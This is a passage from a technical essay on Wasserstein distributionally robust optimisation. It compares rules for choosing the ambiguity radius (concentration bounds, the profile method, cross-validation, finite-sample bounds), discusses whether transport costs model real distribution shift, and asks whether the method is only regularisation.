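where η is the acceptable probability of failure and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d, the tails and the transport cost.

Because of the exponent 1/d, halving ε takes 2ᵈ times as much data. A modeller who has 1,000 points would need 1,024,000 if there are 10 features, and over a billion if there are 20.

A better inequality would not help much. Suppose ten features are uniform on a unit cube, and distance is the ℓ∞ norm. The region within 0.23 of each training point has volume at most 0.46¹⁰ ≈ 0.0004, so 1,000 training points leave more than half of the cube uncovered. At least half of the true probability is therefore more than 0.23 from every training point, and the order-1 distance between P and P̂ is at least 0.115 for any sample of this size. With 1,024,000 points, the same argument gives a lower bound half as large. Kuhn and colleagues call the rate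 essentially optimal in their 2019 tutorial, but point out that the ball doesn't have to contain P for the worst-case loss to be a valid upper bound.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues simulated this with ten independent standard normal features, labels from a logistic model with β = (10, 0, …, 0), ℓ∞ distance and κ = 1. For the worst-case loss to be at least as high as the loss on 10,000 test points in 95% of 100 runs, ε had to be about 0.2 with 10 training points, 0.02 with 100 and 0.003 with 1,000. These radii shrink roughly as 1/N.

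The paper wrongly interprets this percentage as the probability that the ball contains P. The volume argument, applied to the normal distribution, shows that P is at least 0.29 away from any 1,000 training points, nearly 100 times the radius of 0.003. The upper bound on the loss held even though P was far outside the ball. As ε increased, average accuracy rose until the bound held in almost every run, and then accuracy fell, so a ball large enough to contain P would have made the classifier worse.

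### Keeping the true coefficients plausible

The profile method of Blanchet and colleagues sets the radius using a condition on the coefficients only. Let β° be the coefficients with the lowest true expected loss. The ball must contain at least one distribution, not necessarily P, under which β° also minimises the expected loss. The method uses the smallest radius for which this holds with, say, 95% probability.

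The simplest example is a model that predicts a single constant with squared loss, so the best constant under any distribution is its mean. Shifting every training point by the difference between the true mean and the sample mean gives a distribution with the true mean. No closer distribution has that mean, so the required radius is the size of the difference, which is typically about σ/√N. With σ = 1 and N = 100, a radius of 0.2 is enough for about 95% of samples. If each point is a vector with d entries, the same shift works, and its length still falls as N^(−1/2). The concentration radius shrinks much more slowly because it has to account for every detail of the distribution, whereas the profile method only has to match d numbers.

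In linear regression with squared loss, β° is optimal under a distribution Q if

E_Q[(y − β°·x)x] = 0,

so the noise must be uncorrelated with every feature. In a finite sample there are always some chance correlations, of order N^(−1/2), and the radius has to be large enough for the adversary to remove them by moving the features. Take the ℓ∞ norm and a fixed response, which give the square-root lasso. If the noise is normal and each feature has a mean square of 1, a sufficient radius for large N is

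ε = √(π/(π − 2)) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √N,

where 1 − α is the confidence level and Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. The first factor is about 1.66. (The paper prints it without the square root, as 2.75, which is larger than its own theorem requires.)

For 95% confidence and 600 features, this radius is about 0.35 with 350 training points and 0.065 with 10,000. It grows roughly as √log d, where d is the number of features, so six million features would need a radius only 46% larger than 600 features do. The noise level does not appear in the formula, for the reason given earlier for the square-root lasso.

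For logistic regression with fixed labels, the modeller simulates normal vectors with the same second moments as the features, finds the 95th percentile of their norm, and divides it by √N. With ten independent standard normal features, ℓ∞ distance and 1,000 points, this gives ε ≈ 0.089. That is about 30 times the radius that was enough in the 2015 simulation. The two aren't directly comparable, because that simulation allowed label flips and tested the loss instead of the coefficients.

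Blanchet and colleagues also prove that the robust solution is optimal for some distribution in the ball. The set of β that are optimal for at least one distribution in the ball is an approximate 95% confidence region for β°, so the fitted coefficients always lie in that region. The guarantee is asymptotic and, apart from the square-root lasso result, the theory assumes d stays fixed while N grows, so it gives little assurance when there are few data points per feature.

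### The profile method against cross-validation

Blanchet and colleagues compared the two by repeating the earlier square-root lasso simulation with 600 features instead of 300 and the same noise variance of 100. The table shows the mean squared error on 10,000 test points, averaged over 100 repetitions. The first two methods fit the square-root lasso and differ only in how they choose ε.

| Training points | Profile method | Cross-validation | Ordinary least squares |
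|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 109.5 | 104.5 | – |
| 700 | 103.2 | 99.9 | 699.1 |
| 3,500 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 102.0 |
| 10,000 | 94.9 | 98.6 | 99.5 |

Some of these errors are suspiciously low: they are below the noise variance. The repetitions probably shared a single test set with unusually little noise. With 10,000 training points, the profile method's error had a standard deviation of only 0.36 between repetitions, whereas drawing a new test set each time would alone have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. The differences between methods are therefore more informative than the error levels.

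Cross-validation did better with 350 or 700 training points, and the profile method did better with more. But the comparison in the later rows may be unfair to cross-validation. Its test error did not improve between 3,500 and 10,000 points, and its training error was higher than the profile method's, which means it used a larger penalty. Perhaps none of the penalties it tried was small enough.

On the diabetes data, the profile method had a test error of 0.60, compared with 0.57 for cross-validation. The profile method needs only one fit, so it seems to be a good substitute when computing time matters. In the 600-feature simulation, the worst-case loss exceeded the noise variance of 100 in 96% to 97% of repetitions, close to the intended 95%.

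### What cross-validation can and cannot tell

Cross-validation doesn't require light tails, normal noise or a correct linear model, and it can tune the label cost κ at the same time as ε. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, notes that it is the usual choice in practice. Cross-validation needs one fit for every combination of radius and data split, which takes little computation for the square-root lasso but a lot for the exact model with categorical features. It also gives no upper bound on the true loss.

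A more serious limitation is that cross-validation doesn't account for distribution shift. All the splits come from the same population, so it finds the radius that works best for new data from that population, which may be far too small to protect against a different one. Holding out a whole hospital or the most recent year is a better test than holding out random points, provided that future shifts resemble the difference between the held-out data and the rest.

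The theoretical rules have the same limitation, because their radii shrink to zero as N grows. Shrinking is right for sampling error, but more data do not make a future shift smaller. If a sensor might add 0.1 to every reading, a ball meant to contain the shifted distribution needs a radius of 0.1 plus an allowance for sampling error, even with a million training points. The modeller has to get the 0.1 from knowledge of the sensor or from past changes.

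### Later bounds without the exponent 1/d

The profile method avoids the exponent 1/d but gives only an asymptotic guarantee. Gao proves a bound for finite samples. For orders p from 1 to 2 and under suitable conditions on P and the loss, a radius of order N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, ensures with high probability that

true loss ≤ worst-case loss + a remainder of order 1/N

for every β at once. The constants depend only mildly on the dimension in the applications that Gao works out, which include linear prediction, the newsvendor problem and portfolio selection.

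This is possible because the bound only needs to hold for the losses that the model can produce, which are a small part of all possible functions. For any one of these losses, the average over N points is typically within a multiple of N^(−1/2) of its expected value. The order-1 distance between P and P̂, however, depends on all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, by the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem. In high dimensions, some of these functions fit the gaps between the training points closely, which makes the distance large.

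Wu and colleagues use the structure of linear predictors more directly. The loss depends on the features only through β·x, so they project the ball onto one dimension. With 1,000 training points and a standard normal β·x, the order-1 distance between the true and empirical distributions of β·x averages about 0.04. For the ten normal features of the 2015 simulation, the distance between the full distributions was at least 0.29. Their radius scales as N^(−1/2) for any order p, and increases to √(log N / N) if the bound must hold for all β at once. They assume light tails and coefficients that are bounded and not too close to zero.

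These results justify the rate N^(−1/2), but the modeller still needs the constant in front, and the constants in finite-sample proofs tend to be larger than necessary. For linear regression with many features, Aolaritei and colleagues calculate the best constant instead of bounding it. They let d and N grow in proportion and show that the average squared error of the coefficients approaches a fixed value, which they find by solving a small min-max problem with at most four scalar variables. Solving this problem for a range of radii shows which radius gives the smallest error, without fitting the model.

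They tested the curve with a ratio d/N of 0.8, noise with a variance of 0.1 and roughly 10% of the true coefficients nonzero. It matched simulations well once d reached about 500, for both the absolute loss with p = 1 and the squared loss with p = 2. The theory assumes independent normal features with equal variances, Euclidean distance and fixed responses, but the curve also gave the right radius when the features had Bernoulli or Poisson distributions.

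The calculation is hard to use in practice because it requires the variance of the noise and the average squared size of the true coefficients. For losses other than the squared loss, it requires the whole noise distribution. A modeller rarely knows these, and estimating them brings back some of the uncertainty that the method was supposed to remove. The calculation does show how the best radius depends on each of them.

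| Rule | Condition on ε | How ε shrinks with N | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | The ball contains P | N^(−1/d) | Far too cautious with more than a few features |
| Profile method | The ball contains a distribution for which β° is optimal | N^(−1/2) | Mostly asymptotic |
| Later finite-sample bounds | The worst-case loss covers the true loss, up to a small remainder in Gao's version | N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors | Cautious constants |
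| High-dimensional calculation | Lowest error in the coefficients | N^(−1/2), with d/N fixed | Needs the noise level and the size of the true coefficients |
| Cross-validation | Lowest error on held-out data | No fixed rate | Many fits and no upper bound |

### Does the transport cost describe real changes?

The transport costs in the earlier sections were mostly chosen because they lead to simple formulas. Order 1 suits the log loss, order 2 suits the squared loss, and an infinite label cost removes the extra terms from both. This simplicity is not evidence that the resulting balls contain the changes a modeller should worry about.

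An ordinary norm does not account for how features vary together. Suppose two blood pressure readings each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Raising both by 1 has the same Euclidean length as raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1, although the second change is much less common in patients. One remedy is to measure a change v by √(v·Σ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The first change then has length 1.01 and the second 6.32. The dual norm becomes √(β·Σβ), the standard deviation of the predictions β·x.

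This changes which models the penalty favours. The Euclidean norm is 1.41 for both β = (1, 1) and β = (1, −1). With the covariance-based cost, the penalties are 1.97 and 0.32, so a model that relies on the difference between the two readings is hardly penalised. That makes sense if a sicker population has higher values of both, but it is dangerous if the clinic might replace one device, because that would change the difference between the readings.

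Estimating the transport cost from the training features can go wrong, because it treats whatever varied little in the past as unlikely to change in future. Standardising the features, as Blanchet and colleagues did, is a simple version of this, because it makes the transport cost depend on each feature's training variance. Past shifts are a better guide if the modeller has data on them. With data from several hospitals, one could estimate Σ from the differences between the hospitals' average patients. But with five hospitals and 30 features, those differences span at most four independent directions, and the transport cost of a move in any other direction would be infinite unless the modeller adds a baseline variance. Learning the transport cost from the same data as the model also complicates the guarantees above, which assume that it is fixed in advance.

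The infinite label cost is even harder to defend. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider the belief behind it untenable in most applications. It also does not generally cover covariate shift, in which the distribution of the features changes but the relationship between features and response stays the same, although Aolaritei and colleagues defend it on that ground. Suppose y = 2x + noise and the mean of x rises from 0 to 1. The mean of y then rises from 0 to 2. The shifted distribution is outside the ball at any radius, because an infinite label cost fixes the responses. The ball instead contains distributions in which x moves and y does not, which breaks the relationship between them. This is a reasonable model of measurement error in the features, such as a faulty sensor, but a poor model of a new population.

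A third problem is that one global budget lets the adversary concentrate its changes wherever they do the most damage. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that Wasserstein balls may therefore contain "highly irrelevant distributions", which are very unlikely to have produced the data. They divide the space into regions and give each region its own budget for transporting the probability that starts there. The dual then has one multiplier λₖ per region instead of a single λ, and the inner maximisation for each training point uses the multiplier of the region containing that point. They choose the budgets by simulation to reach a given coverage, and report that their sets can lead to better decisions than Wasserstein balls. They do not yet have a finite-sample guarantee.

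Dividing ε into local budgets for different regions doesn't change the worst-case loss when the loss is convex, p = 1 and the features have no limits. Every λₖ must then be at least the Lipschitz constant L, for the same reason as before, so the worst case is the average loss plus L times the sum of the local budgets. For the squared loss with p = 2, giving every training point an equal budget produces the worst-case loss of adversarial training. With the three residuals used earlier, this lowers the worst case only from 3.356 to 3.343. Local budgets should matter more when labels can flip, because they stop the adversary from using the whole budget on the few points with the largest margins.

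It is still largely an open question whether any of these costs helps with real distribution shifts. Most of the experiments in earlier sections used random splits of one data set, artificial attacks or simulated shifts. The TableShift benchmark tested three DRO variants on real shifts, and they lost as much accuracy as ordinary models.

### Is it only regularisation?

When the worst-case expected loss equals the average loss plus a norm penalty, and the modeller picks ε by cross-validation, Wasserstein DRO gives the same fitted coefficients and predictions as the regularised model. For these problems, a sceptic who says that Wasserstein DRO merely renames an old method is right about the coefficients.

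The theory gives the penalty a meaning. In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues write that the robust interpretation offers insight into why regularisation works so well in practice. Gao shows that, for small radii, the penalty is ε times a measure of how strongly the loss varies with the data, and that the same quantity limits how far the true loss can exceed the training loss. The interpretation can also guide decisions. For example, if one sensor is twice as precise as another, a modeller can halve the penalty on the more precise sensor's coefficient. The minimised objective, which usually has no particular meaning in regularised regression, becomes an upper bound on the loss for a stated set of distributions.

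But this isn't the only way to interpret a norm penalty, since the square-root lasso also has an older derivation that doesn't use a set of distributions. Good results with a norm penalty are therefore weak evidence that the data shifted in the way the Wasserstein ball describes.

The theory also provides a rule for the size of the penalty. For the square-root lasso, the statisticians who introduced it in 2011 already had a rule of the same form. The profile method's radius is larger by the factor of 1.66. Blanchet and colleagues reasonably see the agreement as support for their approach, but the new theory did not improve the penalty here. The profile method is more useful as a general recipe, because it applies to any model whose best coefficients solve a set of equations like the one above, including logistic regression.

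The strongest reply is that the equivalence with regularisation fails for some problems, such as those with label flips or categorical features. It fails more mildly for quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of the response. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* shows that for p > 1 the robust problem has the same slopes as ordinary regularisation but a different intercept, and the difference depends on the radius. Standard regularisation software would therefore give the right slopes but predict the wrong percentile under the worst case.

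The models for label flips and categories are new, but they usually improved accuracy by less than one percentage point in the logistic regression experiments described earlier.
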